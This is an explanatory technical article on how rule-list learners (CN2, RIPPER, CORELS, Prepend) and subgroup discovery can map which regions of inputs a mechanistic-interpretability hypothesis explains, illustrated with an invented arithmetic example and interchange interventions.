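# Rule lists and subgroup discovery for dividing a model's behaviour into explainable regions

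## What does it mean to divide a model's behaviour into explainable regions?

A trained neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody wrote down the procedure it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by proposing an explanation of how the network reaches its answers and testing it on many inputs. But a network may handle different inputs in different ways, so an explanation that fits some inputs may not fit the rest. Rule learning and subgroup discovery are older methods from machine learning and data mining that search a dataset for groups of cases that a person can describe in a few words and in which some statement holds. If the statement is "this explanation works", the search looks for the regions of inputs that each explanation fits.

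Such a map is needed whenever an explanation passes, say, 70% of its tests, because the percentage doesn't show where the failures are. They may be scattered over all the inputs, so that the explanation is roughly right everywhere, or the explanation may be exactly right for one sort of input and wrong for another. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analysis with this same 70% figure is mostly successful or could be "a completely misleading explanation". Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, likewise object that a single overall score gives little information about where a hypothesis is faithful to the network.

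How people should use the explanation depends on whether its failures are scattered or concentrated. If they are scattered, a user should expect the explanation to be right seven times in ten on any kind of input, and a researcher should look for the detail it gets slightly wrong. If they are concentrated, the user should first check what sort of input they have, and the researcher can keep the explanation, narrow its scope and look for a second one to cover the rest.

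### Rules and regions

A condition is a yes-or-no test on an input, such as "both numbers being added are below 50". A rule is an if-then statement whose "if" part is one condition or several joined by "and". A rule covers an input when the input meets all of the rule's conditions. A region is any set of inputs, so the inputs that a rule covers form a region.

Fürnkranz (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, works with a small table of 18 people. It records their education, marital status, sex and whether they have children, along with the type of car each one drives. Take the rule "if the person is male and has no children, then he drives a sports car". It covers five of the 18 people. Four of the five do drive a sports car and the other drives a mini. Two fractions describe how the rule fares:

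- Coverage is the share of all inputs that the rule applies to, here 5/18, or 28%.
- Precision is the share of the covered inputs for which the "then" part is true, here 4/5, or 80%.

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) defines the two terms in the same way, but usage varies. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) calls precision "confidence" and uses "coverage" for the number of people a rule applies to, which would be 5 here. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines both terms over a probability distribution instead of a fixed table. Coverage is then the chance that the rule applies to a randomly drawn input, and precision is the chance that its "then" part is true when it does apply. Under these definitions, the 18 people are only a sample, and 80% is an estimate that could change with more people.

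A region can be specified by listing its members, which in the car example are people 2, 6, 8, 13 and 16 in the table, or by stating the rule that picks them out. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) calls the rule the "description" or "intent", and the set of records that satisfy it the "cover" or "extent". Either one identifies the region within the table, but only the rule can be applied to someone new. Fürnkranz holds back six further people to test the rules on, one of whom is a single man with secondary education and no children. He isn't on any list drawn from the original 18 people, but the rule applies to him and correctly predicts that he drives a sports car.

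A rule can be wrong about a new person. Two other rules in Fürnkranz's example make no mistakes on the original 18 people, but each misclassifies one of the six new people. Unlike a bare list of members, though, a rule makes definite predictions about new cases that somebody can check. Rewriting the list as one very narrow rule per member doesn't help, because each rule would cover only the case it came from, whereas a useful rule relies on properties that old and new inputs can share.

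Some explanations don't specify the region of inputs they apply to, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues call "unclear coverage". For example, an explanation of one prediction by a sentiment classifier might give the word "not" a positive weight, which is right for "This movie is not bad" but wrong for a sentence containing "not good". They instead propose explaining the prediction with a rule, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the classifier almost always predicts a positive sentiment". A reader can tell that this rule applies only to sentences containing both words.

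If a task has few enough possible inputs, a region can be defined by listing the inputs in it. Pîslar and colleagues study a network that adds three whole numbers between 1 and 10. Only 1,000 such prompts exist, so they can assign each one to an explanation. Most tasks have too many possible inputs to list. Li and colleagues also start with a list, of tested inputs on which an explanation works, but then train a classifier to predict whether an unseen input belongs with them. In one of their tasks, the prompt describes ten groups of things (for example, John fills a cup with beer) and then asks about one group. For this task, the classifier amounted to a readable rule that placed a prompt in the well-explained region if the question concerned one of the first three groups or the last.

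### Testing a claim about mechanism

A rule such as the one about "not" and "bad" describes what a model outputs. A mechanistic hypothesis goes further by claiming which intermediate quantities the model computes on the way to its output, and where. A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or add all three in one step. Its outputs would be the same in each case, so a researcher has to intervene in the computation to tell which method it uses.

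*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to do this, using the example of adding three numbers. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, guesses where in the network each of its intermediate values sits, and tests the guess with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the model's internal state on one input with the corresponding part from another input.

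Suppose the prompt is 4+2+8 and the model answers 14. The hypothesis is that the model first computes X+Y, the sum of the first two numbers, at a certain location in its middle layers. Here that sum is 6. The test needs a second prompt with a different value of X+Y, such as 3+9+7, where the sum is 12.

1. Run the model on 3+9+7 and save the internal values at the location.
2. Run the model on 4+2+8, and overwrite the values at the same location with the saved ones.
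3. Let the model finish, and read off its answer.

If the location holds X+Y and the later layers make use of it, the model now adds 12 to 8 and answers 20. If nothing at the location matters to the sum, the answer stays at 14. If the location already holds the finished total, the answer is 19. (The prompts come from Pîslar and colleagues, whose figure has a slip in the addition and shows 11 and 19 in place of 12 and 20.)

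An answer of 20 supports the hypothesis but does not prove it. If the location held Y+Z instead, the model would add its own X (4) to the imported Y+Z (9+7=16) and also answer 20. Using 3+9+5 as the second prompt distinguishes the two hypotheses, because X+Y still predicts 20 while Y+Z predicts 18. Researchers therefore run many such swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps whose result the hypothesis predicts correctly.

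Every swap involves two inputs, so an IIA of 70% does not mean that the hypothesis fits 70% of the inputs. If swaps succeed exactly when both prompts lie in a certain region, a region containing 84% of the prompts would produce an IIA of about 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%. A high score can also be uninformative. In Pîslar and colleagues' experiment, the hypothesis that the network holds the full sum somewhere before it answers scored 100% at every layer, but it does not explain how the network computed the sum. The score also depends on what the researcher chose to test. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA and similar scores as averages over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and warns that informal evaluations can easily miss rare but important failures.

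Other studies describe a mechanism as a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on some data. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) measures it for circuits by how strongly the circuit alone favours the correct answer, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead measures how far the circuit's output probabilities differ from the full model's. Researchers often define the score ad hoc, as *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out, so a faithfulness score means little without its formula. Rai and colleagues cite several studies that found more than one mechanism within a single task.

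### An invented example

The following example is an invention, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A language model receives 1,000 prompts, each asking for the sum of two numbers, and answers all of them correctly. (Li and colleagues likewise keep only the inputs that their model gets right, so that failures of the explanation do not mix with failures of the model.) Two conditions describe the prompts:

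- A: both operands are below 50.
- B: an operand ends in 5.

The prompt 25+31 satisfies both conditions, 12+34 only A, 65+72 only B, and 68+71 neither.

A researcher has two competing mechanistic hypotheses, H1 and H2, about how the model adds. For each hypothesis, the researcher runs one interchange intervention on every prompt, using a random partner prompt, and records whether the result matches the hypothesis's prediction. Attributing the result to only one of the two prompts is a simplification, because the partner may have caused a failure.

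| Prompts | Number | H1 correct | H2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 95 (95%) | 20 (20%) |
| A only | 300 | 270 (90%) | 60 (20%) |
| B only | 150 | 60 (40%) | 135 (90%) |
| Neither | 450 | 75 (17%) | 180 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 395 (39.5%) |

The results are given as counts because, in psychological research cited by Kliegr and colleagues, people made fewer errors of judgment with frequencies such as "80 out of 100" than with percentages. The two counts in the top row add up to 115, although there are only 100 prompts, because two hypotheses can predict the same result for the same swap, as X+Y and Y+Z did when both gave 20.

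H1 predicts the model correctly on only half of the 1,000 prompts, and H2 does worse. But the rule "if A, then H1 predicts the model correctly" covers 400 prompts (40% coverage) and holds for 365 of them (91% precision). On the other 600 prompts, H1 is right only 135 times (22.5%). H2 does well only in the row where B holds without A.

The overall score also depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of them had both operands below 50, and H1's success rates inside and outside that region stayed the same, H1 would score 77.5% overall, with no change in the model or the hypothesis.

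The task is to write short, readable rules for which hypothesis holds on which inputs, and to mark the remaining inputs as unexplained. For this table, the rules assign H1 wherever A holds, H2 where B holds without A, and no hypothesis to the 450 prompts that satisfy neither condition. H2 fits those 450 prompts better than H1 does, but it is wrong about 270 of them, so they remain unexplained. This means that neither hypothesis adequately explains the model's behaviour on these prompts, although the model answers them as correctly as any others. Pîslar and colleagues similarly assign their leftover inputs to a "trivial model", which includes no hypothesis about intermediate steps.

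The answer is easy to read off this table because the two conditions that matter are already in it. A researcher who starts with 50 candidate conditions has 20,875 possible rules of one to three conditions each, and needs a systematic way to search them.

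## How are rule lists learned?

A learner must find good rules among thousands of candidates, and those rules must also work together. In the invented example, the prompt 25+31 satisfies both condition A (both operands are below 50) and condition B (an operand ends in 5). If one rule assigns A to hypothesis H1 and another assigns B to H2, the rules conflict. A decision list, also called a rule list, resolves such conflicts by ordering the rules. The first rule that applies is used, and a default rule at the end handles any input that no earlier rule covers.

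### What a decision list can express

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced rule lists. Each rule pairs one or more conditions, joined by "and", with an output of 0 or 1. The last rule's condition is always true, which makes it the default. The list returns the output of the first rule whose conditions the input meets, so exceptions go before general patterns.

The list "if x1 then 0; else if x2 then 1; else if x3 then 1; else 0" outputs 1 exactly when x1 is false and at least one of x2 and x3 is true. No string of single conditions joined only by "and", or only by "or", can express this. Rivest proved more generally that a k-decision list, whose terms have at most k conditions each, can express everything that a decision tree of depth k can. It can also express any "or" of k-condition terms, any "and" of k-condition "or" clauses, and some functions that fit neither pattern.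 One step of Rivest's proof was wrong, but Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, proved a stronger theorem that implies the result.

A drawback of ordering is that a rule's meaning depends on the rules before it. *Rule Induction with CN2* (Clark and Boswell, 1991) gives a list that classifies anything with feathers as a bird and then anything with two legs as a human. The rule about legs is wrong on its own, since birds also have two legs. In the arithmetic example, the rule "if B, then H2 predicts the model correctly" on its own covers 250 prompts with a precision of 62% (155 of 250). After a rule that takes every prompt satisfying A, it covers 150 prompts with a precision of 90% (135 of 150). Anyone who quotes a rule from the middle of a list therefore has to include the earlier conditions.

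Unordered rules can each be interpreted without the others, but there is no order to decide between rules that conflict. When several rules apply to a case, Clark and Boswell add up the training cases those rules cover for each label and choose the label with the largest total. Across 12 datasets, their unordered rules were on average two percentage points more accurate than their ordered ones, but the rule sets were about twice as large.

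### Why decision lists are learnable

If some k-decision list fits all the examples perfectly, a very simple procedure finds one:

1. Go through the possible terms until one turns up for which all the examples it covers have the same label.
2. Add that term and label to the end of the list.
3. Remove the covered examples, and repeat until none remain.

The procedure never needs to backtrack. A list that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them, so whichever term the learner picks, some list still fits the examples that remain.

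Rivest also showed that a list that perfectly fits a moderate number of random examples will probably be accurate on new inputs. If a list is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that it fits m random examples perfectly is below (1−ε)^m. If there are F possible lists, the chance that at least one of these inaccurate lists fits all the examples is at most F × (1−ε)^m. This falls below a chosen limit δ once m reaches (ln F + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

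The formula also shows that short lists need far fewer examples. The 20,875 candidate rules from the 50 conditions can form about 1.5 × 10^14 lists of three rules. About 360 examples are enough to be 95% sure that any such list that fits them is wrong on at most 10% of inputs. If the list can be any length, the same calculation gives about 2.1 million. However, Rivest's procedure doesn't guarantee a short list, and finding the shortest one that fits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

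The proof also assumes that a perfect list exists. In the arithmetic example, H1 fails on five of the 100 prompts that satisfy both A and B, and no rule built from A and B can separate those five from the other 95, so Rivest's procedure would halt and report that no list fits. Rivest left noisy data as an open problem.

### Learning one imperfect rule at a time

Practical learners keep Rivest's loop but accept rules that are sometimes wrong. This is sequential covering: learn one rule, remove the cases it covers, and repeat on the rest. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, describe an early and influential version. CN2 finds each rule as follows:

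1. Start with an empty rule, which covers every remaining case.
2. Make every possible extension of it by one condition, and score each resulting rule.
3. Keep only the highest-scoring rules (15 in Clark and Niblett's experiments), extend each of these by one more condition, and so on. This is called a beam search.
4. Throughout, keep a record of the best rule so far that also passes a significance test. When there is nothing left to extend, add that rule to the list, with the most common label among its cases as its output.

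CN2 stops adding rules when no candidate passes the test, and finishes with a default rule.

The significance test compares the labels of the covered cases with those expected in a random selection of the same size. Its statistic is 2 × Σ f × ln(f/e), where f is the observed number of cases with a given label and e is the expected number. H1 is right on half of the 1,000 prompts, so 100 random prompts would contain about 50 successes and 50 failures. The rule "A and B" covers 95 successes and five failures, which gives a statistic of 98.9. With two labels, a statistic above 6.63 is significant at the 99% level.

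CN2 originally scored rules by entropy, which is lowest when all the covered cases share a label, so a rule covering a single case gets a perfect score. The significance test only partly fixes this. Clark and Boswell illustrate the problem with three rules, where two labels are equally common. One rule is right on 1,000 of 1,001 cases, one on five of five, and one on one of one. The test rejects the single-case rule, but the five-case rule just passes, with a statistic of 6.93, and then scores better than the far more reliable 1,001-case rule.

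Their remedy is the Laplace correction, which scores a rule as

(cases with the predicted label + 1) / (cases covered + number of labels).

This pulls the score of a small rule towards chance. The three rules now score 99.8%, 85.7% and 66.7%, so the rule with 1,001 cases ranks first. Replacing entropy with this score raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points on the 12 datasets.

We can now use CN2 to learn where H1 works, labelling prompts "yes" if H1 predicts the result correctly and "no" otherwise. To keep the example short, we allow only the conditions A and B, without their negations. The Laplace score is 366/402, or 0.910, for "A" and 96/102, or 0.941, for "A and B", so CN2 puts "A and B" first. After CN2 removes the 100 prompts covered by that rule, "A" is the best rule for the remaining prompts.

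| Rule, in order | Prompts covered | H1 correct | Laplace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A and B, then yes | 100 | 95 (95%) | 0.941 |
| Else if A, then yes | 300 | 270 (90%) | 0.897 |
| Else no | 600 | 135 (22.5%) | – |

Among the remaining 600 prompts, "if B, then no" would score 0.599. Always answering "no" scores 0.774, so the loop ends there. (Clark and Niblett take the default label from the whole training set. Here that would be a tie, at 500 each, so the example takes it from the leftover prompts.)

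The list is correct, but it makes B look relevant to H1 when B may not matter. The two "yes" rules differ in precision by only five points. If B made no difference among the prompts satisfying A, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The significance test doesn't detect this because it compares "A and B" with all 1,000 prompts, not with the broader rule "A".

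### Pruning rules on held-out cases

Cohen (1995) developed RIPPER from an earlier algorithm called IREP in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*. RIPPER learns rules for one label at a time, starting with the rarest, and leaves the most common label as the default. Before learning each rule, it randomly splits the uncovered cases into a growing set (two thirds) and a pruning set (one third), so that it can check the rule on cases that weren't used to grow it.

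RIPPER grows a rule by adding conditions until the rule covers no wrong cases in the growing set. At each step it adds the condition with the highest information gain, which increases with both the rise in precision and the number of right cases the rule still covers. This measure comes from FOIL, a rule learner described in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990). A rule grown this way is usually too specific, so RIPPER then tries deleting conditions from the end of the rule. It keeps the deletion that gives the highest (p−n)/(p+n), where p and n are the numbers of right and wrong cases the rule covers in the pruning set.

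The pruning score matters a good deal. With the pruning set fixed, IREP's score depended only on p−n, so it ranked a rule with 2,000 right and 1,000 wrong cases above one with 1,000 right and one wrong. Cohen attributes IREP's occasional failure to improve with more data to this score. On one noise-free problem, IREP's error stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 examples or 100,000. Cohen's score reverses the ranking, but it depends on precision alone. If the pruning set has the same proportions as the whole table, IREP's score would cut "A and B" back to "A", because "A" has the larger surplus of right cases. Cohen's score would keep "A and B", which scores 0.90 against 0.825 for "A".

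IREP stopped adding rules as soon as a new rule was wrong on more than half of the pruning cases it covered. This error estimate is very noisy for rules that cover few cases, so IREP often stopped too early. The later RIPPER algorithm instead uses the principle of minimum description length (MDL), under which the best rules are those that give the shortest combined encoding of rules and data. After each new rule, RIPPER counts the bits needed to write down all the rules and list the cases they get wrong. It stops when this total is more than 64 bits above the smallest total so far.

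RIPPER then goes back through the rules, from last to first, and deletes those whose removal shortens the encoding. In the example, every prompt that satisfies "A and B" also satisfies "A", and both rules say "yes". Deleting "A and B" changes no prediction and saves bits, which leaves "if A then yes, else no". (Some methods for finding lists of subgroups also rely on MDL.)

Finally, RIPPER reconsiders each rule in turn. It grows one replacement from scratch and another by extending the existing rule, and prunes both to minimise the error of the whole rule set. It then keeps the original or the replacement that gives the shortest encoding. Cohen found that two rounds of this gave error rates no higher than those of C4.5rules, a leading rule learner of the time, on 22 of 37 problems. The two-round version processed 500,000 noisy examples in 61 minutes of computing time, while C4.5rules would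 have needed an estimated 79 years.

### Searching for the best list

Sequential covering chooses each rule before it looks for the next, so the finished list may not be the best one. Checking every list is rarely possible, since 20,875 candidate rules can form about nine trillion ordered lists of three. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best list without checking them all and proves that no other list scores better.

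"Best" here means the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

not counting the default rule. The constant λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, a longer list is worth having only if each extra rule removes errors on more than 1% of the cases.

The greedy list from CN2 misclassifies five prompts with the rule "A and B", 30 with the rule "A" and 135 with the default rule. The shorter list "if A then yes, else no" misclassifies 35 with its rule and 135 with its default, so both lists get 17% of prompts wrong. With λ = 0.01, the penalised error is 0.18 for the short list and 0.19 for the greedy one, so minimising it removes the extra rule.

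A reader can verify by hand that 0.18 is the minimum in this small case. Rules built from A and B can't distinguish between prompts in the same row of the original table, so any list must give them all the same answer. It therefore gets at least the minority in each row wrong: 5, 30, 60 and 75 prompts, or 17% of the total. With the penalty for rules included, any list with at least one rule has an objective value of at least 0.18, and a list with only a default rule has a value of 0.50.

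CORELS does the same kind of reasoning on a large scale, using branch and bound. It builds lists from the top down, one rule at a time. The opening rules' errors are permanent, because later rules apply only to the cases that the opening rules didn't match. Those errors plus the penalty for the opening rules are therefore a lower bound on the total errors plus penalty of every list that begins the same way. If the bound is no lower than the total for the best complete list so far, CORELS discards all of those lists at once.

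Suppose the search has found the list whose error rate plus penalty is 0.18, and now considers lists that open with "if B then yes". This rule misclassifies 95 of its 250 prompts. Whatever rules follow, the list will also be wrong on at least 30 of the prompts that satisfy only A and 75 of those that satisfy neither condition. With the penalty for one rule, the total is at least 0.095 + 0.105 + 0.01 = 0.21, so no list that opens this way can be better than the one already found.

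Other shortcuts follow from the penalty. Deleting a rule lowers the penalty by λ and can add errors only on the cases that the rule decides, so every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share λ of the data, which here is ten of the 1,000 prompts. Once the search has found a list whose error rate and penalty add up to 0.18, it can also ignore lists of more than 18 rules, since their penalty alone would exceed 0.18. If the same rules appear in several orders, the search needs to extend only the most accurate one.

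On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, Angelino and colleagues typically found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. One three-rule list predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using only age, sex and number of prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk-scoring tool.

The proof of optimality covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate rules that the user supplies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that CORELS orders a fixed set of rules. If the condition that matters isn't among them, CORELS will certify the best list that can be built without it. The penalty is also the same for a rule with three conditions as for a rule with one. The same survey describes exact methods that penalise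 each condition instead, which would suit someone who wants the region to be easy to describe.

Exact search may not improve accuracy much. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy methods are often at or near the optimum when researchers can compute it. Angelino and colleagues report that their exact method had similar or better accuracy on new data than two popular greedy tree learners. In the arithmetic example, the greedy list makes no more errors than the optimal one. Exact search is still useful because it removes needless rules and shows when a poor result is due to the conditions rather than the search.

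Bayesian rule lists, which Letham and colleagues introduced in 2015, fall between the two approaches. The method gives every possible list a prior probability, which is higher for short lists with few conditions, and then updates it according to how well the list fits the data. It samples from the resulting distribution, so it explores many more lists than a greedy learner. Each rule gives a probability instead of a yes or no. However, as Angelino and colleagues point out, the user can't tell how far the resulting list is from the best one.

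### Many lists with nearly the same score

Other lists often score almost as well as the best one. The set of all models whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With a tolerance of 0.01, the greedy list in the example belongs to this set, but it makes the same predictions as the best list. Lists in the set that use different conditions are more important.

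Suppose the researcher adds condition C, "the sum is below 100". Every prompt that satisfies A also satisfies C. Suppose only ten other prompts satisfy C, such as 12+61, and H1 is right on two of them. The list "if C then yes, else no" then misclassifies 176 prompts and has an objective value of 0.186, compared with 0.18 for the list that uses A. The list with A suggests that H1 holds when each operand is small, and the list with C suggests that it holds when the total is small. These could point to quite different mechanisms, but the lists differ on only ten of the 1,000 prompts. Seeing both lists, rather than only the better one, gives the researcher a reason to test more prompts like 12+61.

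Branch and bound can find the whole set if it discards a group of lists only when their lower bound exceeds the tolerance. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) extends CORELS to compute the set exactly. *Fairwashing* (2019) instead produces lists in order of score by running CORELS repeatedly, each time removing one of the rules in a list it has already found. That work was a warning that someone with many near-equal explanations of an unfair model can publish the one that makes it look fair. A researcher with a favourite hypothesis could make a similar choice without meaning to.

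Exact enumeration is slow, and *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that existing methods for rule-based models scale poorly as the tolerance, the number of candidate rules or the permitted length grows. Recent progress has mostly been on decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) gives an algorithm that produces trees in order of score, so a user can stop it at any time and still have the best ones.

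In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) gain speed by approximating the Rashomon set. For each way of splitting the data in two, their algorithm, PRAXIS, uses a quick tree learner to estimate how good a tree could be built from that split. It drops the split if even that tree would exceed the tolerance. PRAXIS recovers almost all of the Rashomon set and runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. It is also relevant to rule lists, because a list with one condition per rule is a tree in which at least one branch of every split ends immediately. Heile and colleagues prove that a modified version of PRAXIS finds every near-optimal list of this kind, up to a given length. A user could include rules with several conditions by first defining each combination as a single condition.

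In a falling rule list, the chance of a "yes" must decrease from each rule to the next, so a list for H1 would begin with the region where H1 works best. *Falling Trees* (2026) offers an approximate method for finding the Rashomon set of falling rule lists, and states that no other method exists.

It takes less computation to learn a list from each of many random resamples of the data and compare the results. According to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, resampling usually finds only part of the set but still supports useful statistics about it, but Heile and colleagues stress how many members it misses. Resampling can therefore show that a close rival exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

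### Lists whose outputs are predictors

The lists above output yes or no for a single hypothesis. With several hypotheses, it is more natural for each rule to output one of them. Research on multi-group learning has produced such lists for a different purpose, which is to stop a model with good average accuracy from doing badly on particular groups of people or cases.

The starting point is a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a collection of predictors. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how wrong a prediction is. The goal is a single model that does about as well on every group as the best predictor for that group. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, and Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, independently arrived at the same algorithm, which Tosh and Hsu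 call Prepend:

1. Start with one predictor for all inputs.
2. Look for a group g and a predictor h such that h has a lower loss on g than the current list does. The improvement, multiplied by the group's share of all inputs, must be at least a fixed amount ε.
3. If there is such a pair, put it at the front of the list. Inputs in g now go to h, and the list treats all other inputs as before.
4. Repeat until no such pair exists.

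CN2 and RIPPER add each new rule after the existing ones, whereas Prepend adds it in front, so that it overrides them. The new rule changes predictions only within its group g, so each step lowers the overall loss by the improvement on g times the share of inputs in g. This product is at least ε. The loss starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so Prepend takes at most 1/ε steps, or 100 when ε = 0.01.

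The guarantee follows from the stopping condition. When the algorithm ends, no predictor in the collection beats the list on any group by as much as ε divided by the group's share of inputs. With ε = 0.01, this margin is 2.5 percentage points for a group containing 40% of the inputs and 50 points for a group containing 2%, so the guarantee is weak for small groups unless ε is tiny.

These margins apply to the data the algorithm used for its comparisons. New data adds a further error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For these simple lists, Tosh and Hsu prove a bound that halves when the data increases eightfold. They also give a more complicated algorithm that needs only four times the data to halve the bound, but it outputs a randomised predictor, which would be harder to read as a map. Globus-Harris and colleagues check each proposed pair on held-out data before accepting it.

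A new pair at the front can also undo part of an earlier improvement where two groups overlap. Globus-Harris and colleagues prevent this with "pointer decision lists", in which an entry can send inputs back to an earlier version of the list. Once they accept an improvement on a group, later changes can raise the error on that group only slightly.

A mechanistic hypothesis predicts the result of each interchange intervention, so it can serve as a predictor here. The loss is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. In the arithmetic example, suppose the groups are A, B and "not A", and ε is 0.01. H1 has the lower overall loss, so the algorithm starts with a list that applies H1 to every prompt, which is wrong on 500 of them. Among the 600 prompts outside A, H1 is wrong on 465 and H2 on 285. The algorithm therefore adds "if not A, then H2" to the front of the list, which reduces the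 total number of errors to 320. It then finds no further improvement.

H1 and H2 are each wrong on 95 of the 250 prompts in B, but the finished list is wrong on only 20, because it uses each hypothesis where that hypothesis works. This improvement depended on the choice of groups. If the researcher had supplied only A and B, H2 would not have improved on H1 in either group, so the algorithm would have stopped immediately and used H1 everywhere. The guarantee would still have held for both groups, even though half of the list's predictions would have been wrong.

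The form also requires anyone who submits a group to submit a predictor that does better on it. Globus-Harris and colleagues designed the form for "bias bounties", in which outsiders look for groups that a model handles badly, and this requirement prevents them from reporting groups that are simply hard to predict. For hypotheses about mechanism, the requirement has a drawback, because it can hide a region that no current hypothesis explains, which is a finding in its own right. The finished list assigns H2 to the 450 prompts that satisfy neither A nor B, even though H2 does badly there, because H1 does even worse. To leave such a region unexplained, the researcher would have to add a "no explanation" option with a fixed loss, such as 0.5, and include the region among the groups.

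## How does subgroup discovery find regions where behaviour is unusual?

Subgroup discovery looks for regions, each described by a rule, in which some measured quantity, called the target, differs from its value in the whole dataset. This is a narrower aim than that of a rule list, which has to give an answer for every input and so ends with a default rule. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, trace the field to Klösgen and Wrobel, who introduced it in 1996 and 1997, and to earlier work on "data surveying".

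Hypothesis H2 in the arithmetic example shows most clearly how subgroup discovery differs from prediction. H2 is right on 39.5% of all prompts, on 20% of the prompts in A (both operands below 50), and on 40% of the prompts that satisfy neither A nor B. A classifier trained to predict whether H2 is right would predict "no" for both groups, because H2 is usually wrong in both. A subgroup search would report A, where H2 is right about half as often as it is overall, but not the other group, where its 40% success rate is close to the overall rate.

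Proença (2021) makes the same distinction in *Robust rules for prediction and description*. Machine learning combines rules into a model that predicts new cases, while data mining uses them to describe interesting patterns. Proença wanted, in part, to find groups of flights with above-average delays. A rule that picks out such a group is useful to an airline even if most of the flights it covers leave on time.

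### Scoring a subgroup

A search needs a quality measure, which is a score for ranking the candidates. A common family of measures has the form

coverage^a × (rate in the subgroup − overall rate),

where the user chooses the exponent a between 0 and 1. With a = 1, this is weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc). For a numeric target, such as minutes of delay, averages replace the rates. The table scores four rules from the arithmetic example.

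| Target | Rule | Coverage | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (WRAcc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 correct | A | 40% | 0.4125 | 0.261 | 0.165 |
| H1 correct | A and B | 10% | 0.45 | 0.142 | 0.045 |
| H2 correct | not A | 60% | 0.13 | 0.101 | 0.078 |
| H2 correct | B and not A | 15% | 0.505 | 0.196 | 0.076 |

WRAcc can be computed from counts. At the overall rate of 50%, H1 would be right on 200 of the 400 prompts in A. It is right on 365, a surplus of 165, and dividing the surplus by the 1,000 prompts in total gives a WRAcc of 0.165. The rule "A and B" has a surplus of only 45.

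The exponent sets how much larger the difference must be to make up for lower coverage. At a = 1, a rule with half the coverage of another needs twice the difference to equal its score, and at a = 0.5 it needs about 1.4 times. At a = 0, coverage doesn't matter, so "A and B" beats "A", but a rule that covers a single success would beat both.

Choosing a = 1 also means accepting any group of cases whose rate is even slightly above average, because such a group always adds to the surplus. This is why "not A" scores higher on WRAcc than "B and not A" as a description of where H2 works. The broader rule includes the 450 prompts on which H2 is right 40% of the time, since 40% is just above the average of 39.5%. Its precision is 52.5%, against 90% for the narrower rule. Lowering a from 1 to 0.97 reverses the ranking. WRAcc is therefore a poor way to find where a hypothesis can be relied on, though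 it is reasonable for finding where the hypothesis does better than usual.

Other measures replace the difference in rates with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For numeric targets, it can detect a change in spread or shape as well as in the average. However, KL divergence is never negative, so random variation in a small sample always looks like a departure. Yang and colleagues simulated an unusual subgroup covering 8% of the population and a random sample covering 15%. With 30 cases from the unusual subgroup, and proportionately more from the random one, KL divergence multiplied by coverage ranked the random one higher in over 20% of trials. They also object that any single score fixes one trade-off between size and difference, and they search instead for the most unusual subgroup at every minimum size.

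### Searching the possible rules

The candidate rules form a lattice. The empty rule, which covers every case, is at the top, and each step down adds one condition, so "A and B" lies below both "A" and "B". *SubROC* (2025) calls a longer rule a specialisation of any shorter rule whose conditions it includes. With 50 conditions, the lattice contains 2^50 rules, or about 10^15. Finding the best one is NP-hard (Xu, Walter and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Exceptional Subgroups by End-to-End Maximizing KL-divergence*), so most methods rely on shortcuts.

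The most common shortcut is beam search, which extends only the best rules at each level, as in CN2. The default settings in *Robust subgroup discovery* keep 100 rules at each level and stop at five conditions per rule. With 50 conditions to choose from, this search scores fewer than 17,000 of the about 2.4 million possible rules.

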